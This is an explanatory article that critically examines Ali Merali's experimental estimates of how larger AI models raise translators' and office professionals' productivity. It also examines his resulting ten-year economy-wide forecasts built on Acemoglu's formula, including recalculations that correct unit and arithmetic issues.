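# Ali Merali's scaling estimates and forecasts of AI's economic impact

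## The question Merali asked and the formula he took from Acemoglu

Ali Merali is an economist at Yale University who studies how much more professionals produce as the AI models they use improve. He has run two randomized experiments and used each to estimate how much AI will raise US productivity over ten years. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali 2024) uses an experiment with 300 translators to estimate a gain of 6.9 percent. A second paper with the same title (Merali 2025) uses an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to estimate a gain of about 20 percent.

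Both calculations use a formula from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Acemoglu used his own inputs and estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labor and capital combined, by no more than 0.66 percent over the same ten years. Merali's second figure is thirty times Acemoglu's. Because the formula only multiplies its inputs, the whole difference comes from the numbers the two economists put into it.

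### Training compute and the missing economic link

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a very large body of text and adjusting the model after each error. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and its GPT-4 in 2023, and Merali cites a forecast by the research institute Epoch AI of a similar rise over the following six years.

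Machine-learning researchers know fairly precisely what this spending buys in one respect. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that really came next, averaged over a long text, so a model that predicted every word with certainty would have a loss of zero. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls with training compute along a regular curve, across seven orders of magnitude. In its simplest form the relation is

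L = a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to data. Each tenfold step in compute multiplies the loss by the same number. If b is 0.05, for example, that number is 0.89, and every tenfold step takes 11 percent off the loss. Researchers call regularities of this kind scaling laws.

A lower loss does not directly measure economic value, though. Loss is averaged over easy and hard words, so an 11 percent improvement could make no difference to a translator's work, or it could make the model's drafts good enough to need only a quick check. The finished work also depends on the person who reads and corrects the model's output, and who sometimes makes it worse. Merali calls the relation between loss and the outcomes people care about "non-obvious" in *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, a plain-language account of his research on the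 forum LessWrong, and says this is why he ran the experiments.

Economists had already shown that AI helps people write, code and answer customers faster. Most of those studies compared workers who had a particular AI tool with workers who had none, which measures the tool's value at that time but cannot show how the value changes as models grow. Merali therefore randomly assigned each participant one of thirteen models of different sizes and ages, or no model, and recorded how long the work took and how good it was. He calls the relation between a model's training compute, or its release date, and its users' productivity an economic scaling law. He could use the slope of this relation to project the gains from models that do not exist yet, provided the slope holds beyond the range he measured.

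### From one task to the whole economy

Acemoglu uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, to convert gains in individual workers' speed, such as a translator's, into a gain in US productivity. Under the theorem, a small productivity gain in one part of the economy raises total productivity by that gain times the part's share of output.

Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods and services a year, $5 of which is bookkeeping. New software cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 20 percent. The economy now gets the same bookkeeping for $4 and has $1 of labor and equipment left to make something else, so total productivity rises by about 1 percent, which is 0.05 × 0.20. If the software had cut the cost of a $10 activity by 20 percent, the gain would have been 2 percent. When several activities improve at once, their contributions add up.

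The word "small" in the theorem matters a great deal for how Merali later uses the theorem. An improvement on a task can be stated as a cut in its time or cost, or as a rise in output per minute. For small changes the two numbers are nearly the same, since a 2 percent cut in time is a 2.04 percent rise in output per minute. The gap widens for large changes. A 20 percent cut in time is a 25 percent rise in output per minute, a 50 percent cut is a 100 percent rise, and a 75 percent cut is a 300 percent rise. Unlike a rise, a cut can never exceed 100 percent. If someone entered the 300 percent rise as a saving in the bookkeeping example, the formula would return a gain of 15 percent, or $15 saved on an activity that cost only $5.

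### Acemoglu's four factors

Acemoglu's calculation multiplies four numbers:

TFP gain = exposed tasks × profitable share × labor cost saving × labor share

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent

**Exposed tasks** are those that AI could do or speed up. The figure of 19.9 percent of the economy derives from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 study in which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated occupations by their exposure to language models.

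**Profitable share.** The second factor is the share of exposed tasks that firms could profitably automate. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied tasks that could be done by computer vision, meaning software that interprets images. For each task they estimated how well a system would have to perform, what it would cost to build, and whether a business would come out ahead. They concluded that at early-2024 costs, only 23 percent of the wages paid for vision tasks would be worth automating. Acemoglu applies this figure to all exposed tasks over ten years, which extends it from images to language and from early-2024 costs to those of the following decade. Multiplying the first two factors gives 4.6 percent of the economy. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, he still expected firms to automate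 only about 5 percent of tasks profitably in the near term.

Acemoglu's third factor is the labor cost saving, the fraction by which AI lowers the labor cost of a task it affects. This matches his definition of the aggregate gain in terms of "average task-level cost savings". He uses 27 percent, the mean of two experimental results, 14 percent and 40 percent. At that rate, work that used to take $100 of labor takes $73.

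The two results measure slightly different things. The lower one comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, who followed customer-support workers while their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. According to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the 14 percent is a rise in issues resolved per hour. The higher one comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, for which Noy and Zhang set writing tasks for 453 college-educated professionals and gave a random half of them ChatGPT. Their 40 percent is a cut in the average time taken.

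A recalculation from these published figures, which is not Acemoglu's own, shows how much the mismatch matters. A worker who resolves 14 percent more issues per hour spends 1/1.14 of the former time on each, a cut of 12.3 percent. The mean of 12.3 and 40 is 26.1 percent, which lowers the TFP gain from 0.66 to 0.64 percent. Acemoglu's shortcut therefore makes little difference as long as both numbers stand for savings. If both are instead converted to rises in output per hour, the 40 percent time saving becomes a 66.7 percent rise, and the mean of 14 and 66.7 is 40.3 percent. The TFP gain is then 0.99 percent, half as large again as Acemoglu's figure, from the same evidence.

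The labor share is the part of a task's cost that goes to wages. The rest goes to capital, such as computers and buildings, and in this calculation AI saves nothing on capital. If labor makes up 53.5 percent of the cost, a 27 percent saving on labor reduces the total cost of the task by 14.4 percent.

Sources give two values for this last factor. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator that compares several forecasts, lists 53.5 percent for Acemoglu and 57 percent for the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula in 2024. Merali also uses 57 percent, which he describes as Acemoglu's figure, unchanged. Multiplying 57 percent by Acemoglu's other inputs gives 0.70 percent.

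The most likely explanation is that Acemoglu revised the labor share. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), an early comment on his first draft, gives the headline result as 0.71 percent. The formula produces that result with a labor share of 57 percent if the product of the first two factors is rounded to 4.6 percent. The later version gives 0.66 percent, which fits a labor share of 53.5 percent. If so, Merali kept the draft's value, which makes his results only about 6.5 percent (not percentage points) larger than they would be with the newer one.

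### Ten-year gains and annual rates

All these results are cumulative. A TFP gain of 0.66 percent means that after ten years the economy gets 0.66 percent more out of the same labor and capital than it would have without AI. Readers used to growth statistics can easily mistake such a figure for an annual rate. Marginal Revolution warned against this when the draft appeared, saying that the claim was about 0.07 percent a year and that 0.71 percentage points a year would have been a plausible forecast.

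The annual figures below are the constant rates that compound to each ten-year total. Those for Merali are computed from his published totals.

| Estimate | Gain over ten years | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| Merali, from translators | 6.9% | 0.67% |
| Merali, from consultants, analysts and managers | about 20% | 1.8% |

Even the largest of these is small compared with what some people in the AI industry expect. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, quote Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Ten years at 10 percent would make the economy 159 percent larger. Moll and Imas think such rates are extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and offer 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline.

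Those are growth rates of GDP, which can also grow because firms add machines or workers. When AI raises productivity, investment becomes more attractive, so GDP should rise by more than TFP. This is why Acemoglu can pair a TFP gain of roughly 0.55 percent, the number Lichtenberg reports from June 2026, with a GDP gain of 1 to 1.5 percent over the decade. Merali's 2025 paper labels its result a "Total GDP Gain", but the formula gives the gain in TFP.

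### Acemoglu's case and Merali's objection

Acemoglu calls the effects he finds "nontrivial but modest". He reasons that widespread automation can still do little for productivity if it saves little on each task, either because the machine is only slightly cheaper than the person it replaces or because the cost of fitting it into a business cancels the saving. He also thinks 0.66 percent may be too high, because the early experiments used tasks that are easy to learn. Allowing for harder tasks brings his estimate below 0.53 percent. He told Lichtenberg that very large gains from automation would require "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across nearly all kinds of work), which he doubts is near. He sees more promise in AI that lets people offer new services, which his four factors do not cover.

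He also acknowledges that the calculation excludes scientific advances such as the prediction of protein shapes, and he expects little from displaced workers moving into other jobs. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he says critics could fairly argue that the exclusions are "a big deal" or that "the numbers for the things included are too modest".

National statistics cannot yet show how large the ten-year gain will be. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity growth so far. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so the effect in 2026 should be small whether the ten-year gain turns out to be 1 percent or 20 percent.

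Merali accepts Acemoglu's framework, though he considers it very pessimistic because it ignores faster research and any change in the kinds of work people do. He disputes some of the numbers in it, mainly the 27 percent saving. The call-center assistant ran on a GPT model from 2020 or 2021, which Merali estimates used around 10^23 FLOP of training compute. The ChatGPT model in the writing experiment used around 10^24, and by the time he tested translators in 2024, the largest models were at around 10^25. Acemoglu's average therefore mixes two generations of AI that are both out of date, and he applies it to an entire decade in which developers will keep building larger models. Merali also objects to the 23 percent, since a language model needs no cameras and costs very little to run.

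A forecast for the 2030s should not rest on a chatbot from 2021, and Hulten's theorem does not require the saving on a task to stay at the level the first experiments found. But the correct forecast is not necessarily much larger. That depends on how much the gain rises with each tenfold increase in training compute, which the call-center and writing studies can't show because each tested only one AI tool.

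## The 2024 estimate from translators

In the summer of 2024, Merali set out to measure that slope with translators. He publicly registered the trial as *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, a title he reused for his later LessWrong post. In the registration, he planned to recruit 336 professionals and committed to a main outcome, the relation between productivity and the logarithm of training compute, so he could not pick a more flattering measure afterwards. He ended up with 300 translators from the freelance sites Freelancer and Fiverr, in equal groups working from English into Spanish, Hindi and Arabic.

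### The experiment

All the participants had worked as translators for at least a year, and over 70 percent for three years or more. Each first translated a text without any software so that Merali could measure their skill. For the next five texts, participants had one of thirteen models or, in the control group, no AI. Before each text, participants practiced with the model they were about to use. The texts took about ten minutes each and included an economics abstract on drug prices, a politician's question about a poor English harvest and a passage of fiction.

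Three experienced translators graded every translation on a seven-point scale. Merali paid them extra when their grades were close to the other graders' average. Participants earned $10 for the full set and a $2 bonus for each text with an average grade of six or more, which encouraged them to work both quickly and well.

Translators took an average of 601 seconds per text without AI and 414 seconds with one of the thirteen models, a 31 percent reduction. The average grade rose from 4.51 to 4.71, but the difference could be due to chance.

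Merali then compared the translators who had a model with one another. For each tenfold step in training compute, they

- took 12.3 percent less time per text;
- received grades 0.25 points higher, which is 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the grades spread);
- earned 16.1 percent more per minute, including quality bonuses.

In Merali's linear regression, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the time spent on a text by about 51 seconds, or 12.3 percent of the 414-second average. The line fits loosely because times vary far more between people and texts than between models. His published standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of 20 to 82 seconds, or roughly 5 to 20 percent. The earnings result is less certain than he reports. He gives a p-value of 0.001, meaning a one-in-a-thousand chance of a slope this large if compute made no difference, but the coefficient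 and standard error in his table imply a chance of about one in a hundred.

The slope also differed greatly between translators, with better models mostly helping the slow ones catch up. Merali split the translators at the median time taken on the first text, which they translated unaided. The slower half saved 21.1 percent per tenfold step and the faster half 4.9 percent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

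The thirteen models' training compute spanned just over two orders of magnitude, with the largest using around 10^25 FLOP. Merali's forecast from these models extends five orders of magnitude further.

### From translation to 6.9 percent

The first version of the paper, from September 2024, has no estimate for the whole economy. Merali cited Epoch AI's forecast that leading models might use 10,000 times more training compute within six years, and concluded only that this might have "significant economic implications". He added the 6.9 percent estimate in December.

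Merali could not apply the translators' 12.3 percent to all office work, because other tasks may respond differently. He makes what he calls a weaker assumption, that the ratio between two models' time savings is the same in every exposed task. If a small model saves half as much time as a large one in translation, it also saves half as much in customer support and writing. This lets him estimate what the two studies behind Acemoglu's 27 percent would have found with better models.

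The best model in the translation experiment was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic. Merali estimates that a model as large as the one in the call-center study, around 10^23 FLOP, would give translators 54.9 percent of Sonnet's gain. One as large as the ChatGPT model in the writing study, around 10^24 FLOP, would give them 72.8 percent. Dividing each original result by its share brings it up to date:

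14 / 0.549 = 25.5 percent

40 / 0.728 = 54.9 percent

The figure 54.9 appears in both lines by coincidence. Merali then repeats the step for a model of 10^30 FLOP, which he expects to be on sale by 2030, leaving the rest of the decade for firms to adopt it.

| Model | Call-center study | Writing study | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| As originally tested | 14% | 40% | 27% |
| Best of 2024 | 25.5% | 54.9% | 40.2% |
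| 10^30 FLOP | 39.1% | 84.4% | 61.2% |

The last mean contains a slip, since the average of 39.1 and 84.4 is 61.8. Merali uses 61.2 percent as the labor cost saving in Acemoglu's formula and raises the profitable share to 100 percent:

0.199 × 1.00 × 0.612 × 0.57 = 0.069, or 6.9 percent

Using the correct mean gives 7.0 percent. The estimate also has the same mismatch of units as Acemoglu's average. Converting the call-center figure to a cut in time before scaling it up lowers the result to about 6.7 percent, so neither problem changes the estimate much.

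The formula also limits the gain to 11.3 percent (0.199 × 0.57), which would occur if AI reduced the labor cost of every exposed task to zero. Merali's estimate is three fifths of that limit.

### The missing curve

Merali does not state what curve he used to get from 10^25 to 10^30 FLOP. His figures for both studies grow by the same factor, about 1.54, over those five tenfold steps. The curve below is reconstructed to fit his published tables and is not his own account.

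1. The two older models are one tenfold step apart, and their shares of Sonnet's gain differ by 17.9 percentage points. If one step is worth 51.35 seconds, as in his regression, then Sonnet's whole gain is 51.35 / 0.179, or 287 seconds.
2. The control group took 601 seconds, so a translator with Sonnet takes 314.
3. A chart in the September version gives the slope as 12.65 percent per tenfold step, slightly more than the 12.3 percent in the text. Taking 12.65 percent off 314 seconds five times in a row leaves 160 seconds.
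4. The gain is now 441 seconds, which is 1.54 times 287.

Applied to 25.5 and 54.9 percent, this gives 39.2 and 84.4 percent, almost exactly his figures.

If he had continued the straight line instead, each step would have removed another 51 seconds. Five steps would leave 57 seconds and give a factor of 1.9, and after about six steps the translation would take no time. The saving in the writing study would be 104 percent. With a compounding curve, the translation time never reaches zero because each step removes a share of the remaining time.

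The rate he seems to have compounded is probably too high, because it is the slope of a straight line expressed as a percentage of the average time. The December paper also contains a regression on the logarithm of time, which estimates a constant percentage fall directly and gives a cut of 9.1 percent per tenfold increase in compute. Using that rate from 10^25 FLOP onward lowers the factor to 1.42 and the economy-wide gain to about 6.5 percent.

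### Is the constant ratio conservative?

Merali thinks his ratio assumption probably understates the gains in other occupations, because *GPTs are GPTs*, the study behind the 19.9 percent, ranks translators as the most exposed occupation or close to it. Small models were already good at translation, so they should have produced an unusually large share of the gain there, leaving less for large models to add than in other work.

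This is plausible for tasks that early models could barely do. A model that cannot follow a long legal argument saves a lawyer little time, while a later one might save a lot. But high exposure to AI does not show how the gain divides between small and large models, and the paper's only direct evidence is from translation. Even there, the slopes for the fast and slow halves of the sample differed by a factor of four. In a later experiment with consultants, analysts and managers, Merali found a cut of only 6.3 percent per tenfold step, about half the translators' figure.

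Merali's method multiplies the time saving by 2.11 between 10^24 and 10^30 FLOP, raising it from 40 to 84.4 percent. This constant ratio may be conservative for some tasks, but it cannot hold for any task on which the version of ChatGPT in the writing study already saved more than 47 percent of the time, because the projected saving would exceed 100 percent.

The writing study's result is close to that limit. A time saving of 84.4 percent means an hour's writing takes a little over nine minutes, including the time to give instructions and check the draft. The reconstructed saving for translation is 73 percent. The method therefore predicts that AI will save more time in general business writing than in translation, which Merali chose as an especially exposed occupation.

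Merali's own fitted line would push the figure above 100 percent. The line's constant, which he published in September, implies that a translator takes 454 seconds with a 10^24 model, about 63 seconds longer than his 72.8 percent share implies. If the line sets the times up to 10^25 FLOP and compounding at 12.65 percent sets them beyond that, the gain from a 10^30 model is 2.7 times the gain from a 10^24 model, which turns 40 percent into 108 percent. Merali's shares avoid this impossible result, but he does not explain how he derived them.

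### How large will the models of 2030 be?

Merali takes the 10^30 FLOP from Epoch AI and calls it conservative. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a 2024 report in his bibliography, gave 2 × 10^29 FLOP, a fifth as much, as its main estimate of the largest training run likely to be feasible by 2030. Epoch expected electricity to be the tightest limit, allowing 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP for training spread over several sites, and estimated that chip production would allow 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. The 10^30 figure is within both ranges, but toward the upper end.

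In the reconstruction, replacing 10^30 with 2 × 10^29 lowers the forecast gain only from 7.0 to 6.8 percent. A factor of five is 0.7 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, and at this point on the curve each tenfold step saves little time.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the trend appears set to continue through 2030. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If compute grew fivefold a year from that model's release in July 2025, the largest runs would reach 10^30 FLOP in early 2030, as Merali assumed.

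There are reasons to expect a slowdown. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The leading laboratories have grown faster by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, from May 2026, warns that they may be unable to keep doing so within a few years. Their growth would then depend on total chip production. If the largest training runs had grown only 2.5-fold a year since Grok 4, they would reach about 8 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2030, and the reconstructed estimate would be 6.6 percent. An error about the size of future models therefore matters much less than an error about the slope or which tasks it applies to.

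### What the profitable share contributes

Merali's estimate of 6.9 percent is 10.5 times Acemoglu's 0.66 percent. Raising the profitable share from 23 to 100 percent multiplies the result by 4.3, raising the labor cost saving from 27 to 61.2 percent multiplies it by 2.3, and using the older value of the labor share multiplies it by 1.07. The table below shows the effect of changing one factor at a time, computed from the published inputs with a labor share of 57 percent.

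| Profitable share | Labor cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 23% | 61.2% | 1.6% |
| 100% | 27% | 3.1% |
| 100% | 61.2% | 6.9% |

The experiment is relevant mainly to the second column. The forecast is 1.6 percent if one accepts everything Merali infers from his translators but keeps Acemoglu's profitable share. It is 3.1 percent if one instead ignores scaling and assumes that using language models is profitable wherever they help.

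Merali bases his case for 100 percent on the cost of inference, the cost of running a trained model. Inference for nearly 1,400 translations cost him well under a dollar in total. At the time, a leading model produced 100,000 syllables for $1, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had found that the price of a given level of performance was falling tenfold a year.

He could have put more weight on the fact that Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from computer vision. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates the cost of developing vision systems for more than 420 work tasks. That cost depends on how many separate judgments a system must make and how many categories it must tell apart. A system that helps zoologists identify animals, for example, may have to distinguish 500 species. A firm may have to pay to develop such a system itself, whereas millions of customers can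 share the cost of one general language model that translates, summarizes and drafts. This is a good reason to think the profitable share for language tasks is well above 23 percent.

Prices have also continued to fall. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. The rate of decline starts at 75-fold a year and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. They caution that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

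These prices are for a fixed level of performance, while Merali's forecast depends on firms using the best models of 2030, which may be expensive when they first appear. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* gives a hypothetical example of a complex software task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it. If prices fell tenfold each year, the task would cost $500 two years later. Merali allows about four years for adoption, and even at 4.7-fold a year prices would fall nearly 500-fold in that time. A shortage of computing capacity could slow the decline, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of its findings, includes a May 2026 estimate that demand for model output is growing much faster than supply. Still, inference prices alone are unlikely to keep the profitable share near 23 percent through the mid-2030s.

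However, inference is only part of what a business pays. To use a language model for insurance claims, an insurer has to connect it to customer records, secure the data, train staff, set up checks for errors and decide who is liable for them. In its account of Acemoglu's estimate, MIT's Sloan School of Management describes the unprofitable three quarters of exposed tasks as those where "costs for implementation may exceed the benefits". Merali's translators faced none of these costs. He supplied the model and a practice session, and each translator worked alone on a short text, with no confidential records or existing software involved. His results include the time they spent instructing the model and correcting its output, but not the cost of installing and managing such a system in a firm.

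Merali has no measurement of those costs, so 100 percent is an upper limit on the profitable share rather than an estimate. Each ten-percentage-point reduction in that share lowers the result by about 0.7 percentage points. If using AI were profitable for half of the exposed tasks, his other inputs would give 3.5 percent over ten years, about five times Acemoglu's figure and half his own.

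## The 2025 estimate from consultants, analysts and managers

Merali's first experiment covered only translation, an occupation unusually exposed to AI. For his second, in 2025, he chose more varied office work, such as writing a memo on a public-relations crisis, picking a steel supplier for a construction bid or checking a colleague's statistics. He forecast from the results that AI would raise productivity by about 20 percent over ten years, nearly three times his first estimate.

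### The experiment

More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers took part, most of them through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They had to earn over $40,000 a year, have at least a year's experience in their field and pass a screening survey that excluded about 90 percent of applicants. Merali wrote nine tasks, three for each profession, and each took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for a task if experienced professionals graded their work at least 2 out of 7, and $30 if the grade was 5 or higher.

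This time the thirteen models ranged from Meta's Llama 2 to OpenAI's GPT-5, and a control group again worked without one. Participants used the models through a text-only chat window. Four of the nine tasks were agentic, meaning they needed several steps and outside tools. In one, managers planned how to win back a lost client and charted the timetable in a spreadsheet. The model could suggest dates, but the manager had to build the chart.

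The study changed considerably between plan and publication. In his May 2025 registration, Merali planned for 250 people in five professions to complete 750 tasks with sixteen models. He ended up with twice as many people but fewer than 500 usable submissions. Only 316 of those came from people with access to a model, or about 24 per model, whereas the translators had produced 1,392. The registration names the relation between productivity and the logarithm of training compute as the main analysis, but the published paper leads with the relation between productivity and the model's release date.

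### Effects on speed

Pooling the thirteen models, Merali reports that AI raised earnings per minute, excluding quality bonuses, from $0.69 to $1.24, or by 81.3 percent. Including bonuses, earnings per minute rose 146 percent. The average grade rose from 3.32 to 3.91.

The gains came mostly from tasks that needed only analysis and writing, where AI added $0.83 per minute before bonuses. On agentic tasks it added $0.18, which could easily be due to chance. Part of the gap is probably because participants used AI in a chat window and still had to open the files, run the calculations and send the emails themselves.

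Merali first compared models by release date to see how much the choice of model mattered. Each additional year reduced the time per task by about 8 percent (p about 0.04). The reduction was 10.7 percent on non-agentic tasks and 4.8 percent on agentic ones, and he suggests that agentic work may face more persistent bottlenecks. His appendix supports this only weakly, because the two figures become 10.5 and 9.6 percent once he controls for participants' background, abilities and experience with AI, although the agentic figure is still too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

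The registered main analysis, which tested the effect of training compute, gave a less certain result. A tenfold increase in compute reduced task time by 5.9 percent, with a p-value of about 0.31. (Merali also gives 6.3 percent, the equivalent rise in output per minute.) The standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a 16 percent cut in time to a 6 percent increase, and among consultants the estimated time rises with compute. The experiment therefore does not confirm that larger models make these professionals faster. It also doesn't contradict Merali's translation results, because the 9 to 12 percent cut per tenfold increase found there lies inside the interval.

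### The plateau in quality

Merali also had eleven of the models do the non-agentic tasks on their own, and graded their answers on the same scale. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the grade by 0.51 points, and the strongest models averaged more than 6 out of 7, compared with 3.52 for people without AI.

People with AI scored about 4.3 on average, regardless of the model. People using weak models improved on the models' own answers, which scored 3.3 to 3.7, but those using the strongest models submitted work that scored at least a point lower than the model's own answer. The difference between the two slopes, computed from Merali's tables, is 0.54 points per tenfold step, with a standard error of about 0.22, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

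Merali's explanation is that people can improve work slightly better than their own but "actively degrade" work that is much better. Another possible explanation is that a grade of 5 earned the same bonus as a grade of 7, so participants had no financial reason to aim above 5. Participants also rated their use of the model at only 3.59 out of 5, and some may have asked it for just a paragraph or an idea, whereas the models working alone received the whole assignment. The experiment was not designed to separate these explanations.

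The plateau does not affect the 20 percent forecast, which uses earnings without bonuses and so ignores quality above the pass mark. But it shows that people using a better model do not always produce better work. It also suggests that a firm willing to use the strongest models' answers unedited could get better work and save far more time on such tasks than Merali's participants did.

### From 81.3 percent to 20 percent

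The new forecast keeps Acemoglu's formula, the 19.9 percent of exposed tasks and the labor share of 57 percent. Merali again assumes that AI is profitable on every exposed task. In place of the labor cost saving, he uses a gain calculated as follows:

1. Workers with AI start out 1.813 times as productive as workers without it, from the 81.3 percent rise in earnings per minute.
2. Time per task falls by 8 percent a year. After five years it is 0.92^5, or 66 percent, of what it was.
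3. Workers with AI are then 1.813 / 0.92^5 = 2.751 times as productive as workers without it, a rise of 175.1 percent.
4. The economy-wide gain is 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199, or 19.9 percent.

The 2025 forecast assumes that each year's models will cut task time by the same percentage as the previous year's, whatever the cause. It no longer uses training compute, whereas the 2024 forecast depended on the size of future models.

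Merali stops at year five because he takes it as the average for the decade, but Acemoglu's figure is the gain reached by the end of ten years. Extending Merali's calculation to year ten gives a 317 percent rise in output per minute and a 36 percent economy-wide gain. Merali does not present stopping at year five as an allowance for slow adoption, though it could be defended that way.

Much of the result does not depend on future progress at all. If models stopped improving, the 81.3 percent alone would give 9.2 percent.

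### The starting gain

The 81.3 percent is a $0.56 increase divided by $0.69. The $0.69 is the intercept of a regression that adjusts for profession and task, though Merali describes it as the control group's average. Such an intercept is normally the predicted value for one reference category, which here would be unassisted work on one of the nine tasks. The $0.56 is an average effect over all nine.

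In the same table, the control group's actual average is $0.98. People with AI earned $0.49 more, a rise of 50 percent. Using 50 percent in Merali's calculation lowers the forecast from 19.9 to 14.5 percent.

Even 50 percent looks high given how small the difference in completion times was. The control group took 1,600 seconds on average and the AI group took 1,499, a reduction of 6.3 percent. The difference is not statistically significant, and the 95 percent interval runs from a 22 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase.

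The two measures differ because averaging earnings per minute gives extra weight to the fastest workers. Suppose two people each write a $15 report in 30 minutes, each earning $0.50 a minute. With AI, one finishes in 5 minutes and the other takes 55. They earn $3.00 and $0.27 a minute, so the average more than triples to $1.64. Yet the two reports still take an hour in total, so an employer paying by the hour would save nothing.

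Total time is the more relevant measure because the formula is about costs. A 6.3 percent cut in time is a 6.7 percent rise in output per minute, and using that as the starting gain lowers the forecast to 7.0 percent. However, a few very slow participants can change the average time a lot. The experiment therefore leaves the starting gain very uncertain, and 81.3 percent is the highest of the three figures.

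### The yearly trend and the role of compute

The 8 percent annual cut partly measures the difference between having AI and not having it. Merali counts release dates in months since November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and assigns month zero to participants who had no AI. They supply about a third of the 473 observations behind the trend. Even if every model saved the same amount of time, the group without AI would still be slower, and its place at month zero would make the fitted line slope downward as if newer models were better.

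On non-agentic tasks, quality grades rise by about 0.38 points for each year of release date when the no-AI group is included, a highly significant trend. Among AI users alone, grades do not rise with compute. This is the expected pattern if the no-AI group is producing the trend, but it is not proof, because release date and compute are different measures.

Merali also counts the benefit of having AI twice in his forecast, once in the 81.3 percent and again in the trend. On his fitted line, someone with a model released in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, takes about 20 percent less time than someone with no AI, which raises output per minute by 26 percent. Extending the line five more years, with the rest of his method unchanged, gives an economy-wide gain of 10.3 percent.

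The no-AI group also undermines Merali's estimate that 56 percent of the improvement comes from larger training compute and 44 percent from better algorithms. He starts from the trend in release dates, which gives a total improvement of 0.083 a year in units of log time. Training compute grew about sixfold a year, which accounts for 0.048 of that at 0.0608 per tenfold increase. He attributes the remaining 0.035 to algorithmic progress.

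Those numbers give 58 and 42 percent, the split in the paper's closing discussion. The 56 and 44 percent in the abstract seem to come from a version of the trend with fewer controls. This discrepancy is small, but there are three larger difficulties:

- The total includes participants without AI and the compute slope excludes them, so some of the "algorithmic" remainder may be the difference between AI and no AI.
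- Models with more training compute tend to be newer and to have better algorithms too. A regression on compute alone credits compute with some of that improvement.
- The compute slope is so imprecise that its 95 percent interval would allow compute's share to be anything from below zero to more than the whole improvement.

Estimating both effects together, among AI users only, would address the first two problems. Merali says that he combines release date and compute in one regression, but his appendix does not include the result. The experiment cannot show whether compute or algorithms mattered more.

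### A rise in output where the formula needs a saving

The largest problem with the 20 percent is the unit. Acemoglu's formula needs a labor cost saving, but Merali's 175.1 percent is a rise in output per minute. A worker who is 2.751 times as productive needs 36 percent of the original time, so the saving is 64 percent:

0.199 × 0.636 × 0.57 = 0.072, or 7.2 percent

This is close to the 6.9 percent from 2024, when Merali used a saving of 61.2 percent. His two experiments gave him almost the same estimate of how much labor AI will save on an exposed task. The second forecast is nearly three times the first mainly because he changed the unit. If he had expressed the 2024 saving as a 158 percent rise in output per minute, the 2024 forecast would have been 17.9 percent.

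The 19.9 percent also exceeds the formula's limit of 11.3 percent. For every $100 of costs in the economy, Merali's calculation implies savings of $19.90 on exposed labor that cost only $11.30.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula but enters the gain in a third way, as the fall in the logarithm of a task's cost. For large improvements, this figure lies between the percentage rise in productivity and the percentage cut in cost. In MIT Stone Center's calculator, for example, a log decline of 0.80 equals a 122.6 percent rise in productivity or a 55 percent cut in cost. Merali's 175.1 percent is a log decline of 1.01, which gives 11.5 percent.

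Acemoglu's definition uses the cost saving, so the figure that fits it is 7.2 percent. But Hulten's theorem is a first-order approximation, so it uses each task's share of spending before the improvement and ignores how that share changes afterwards. That change matters when the gain is this large. If bookkeeping becomes much cheaper and firms want no more of it than before, they can save at most what they used to spend on it, but the gain is larger if they order many times more.

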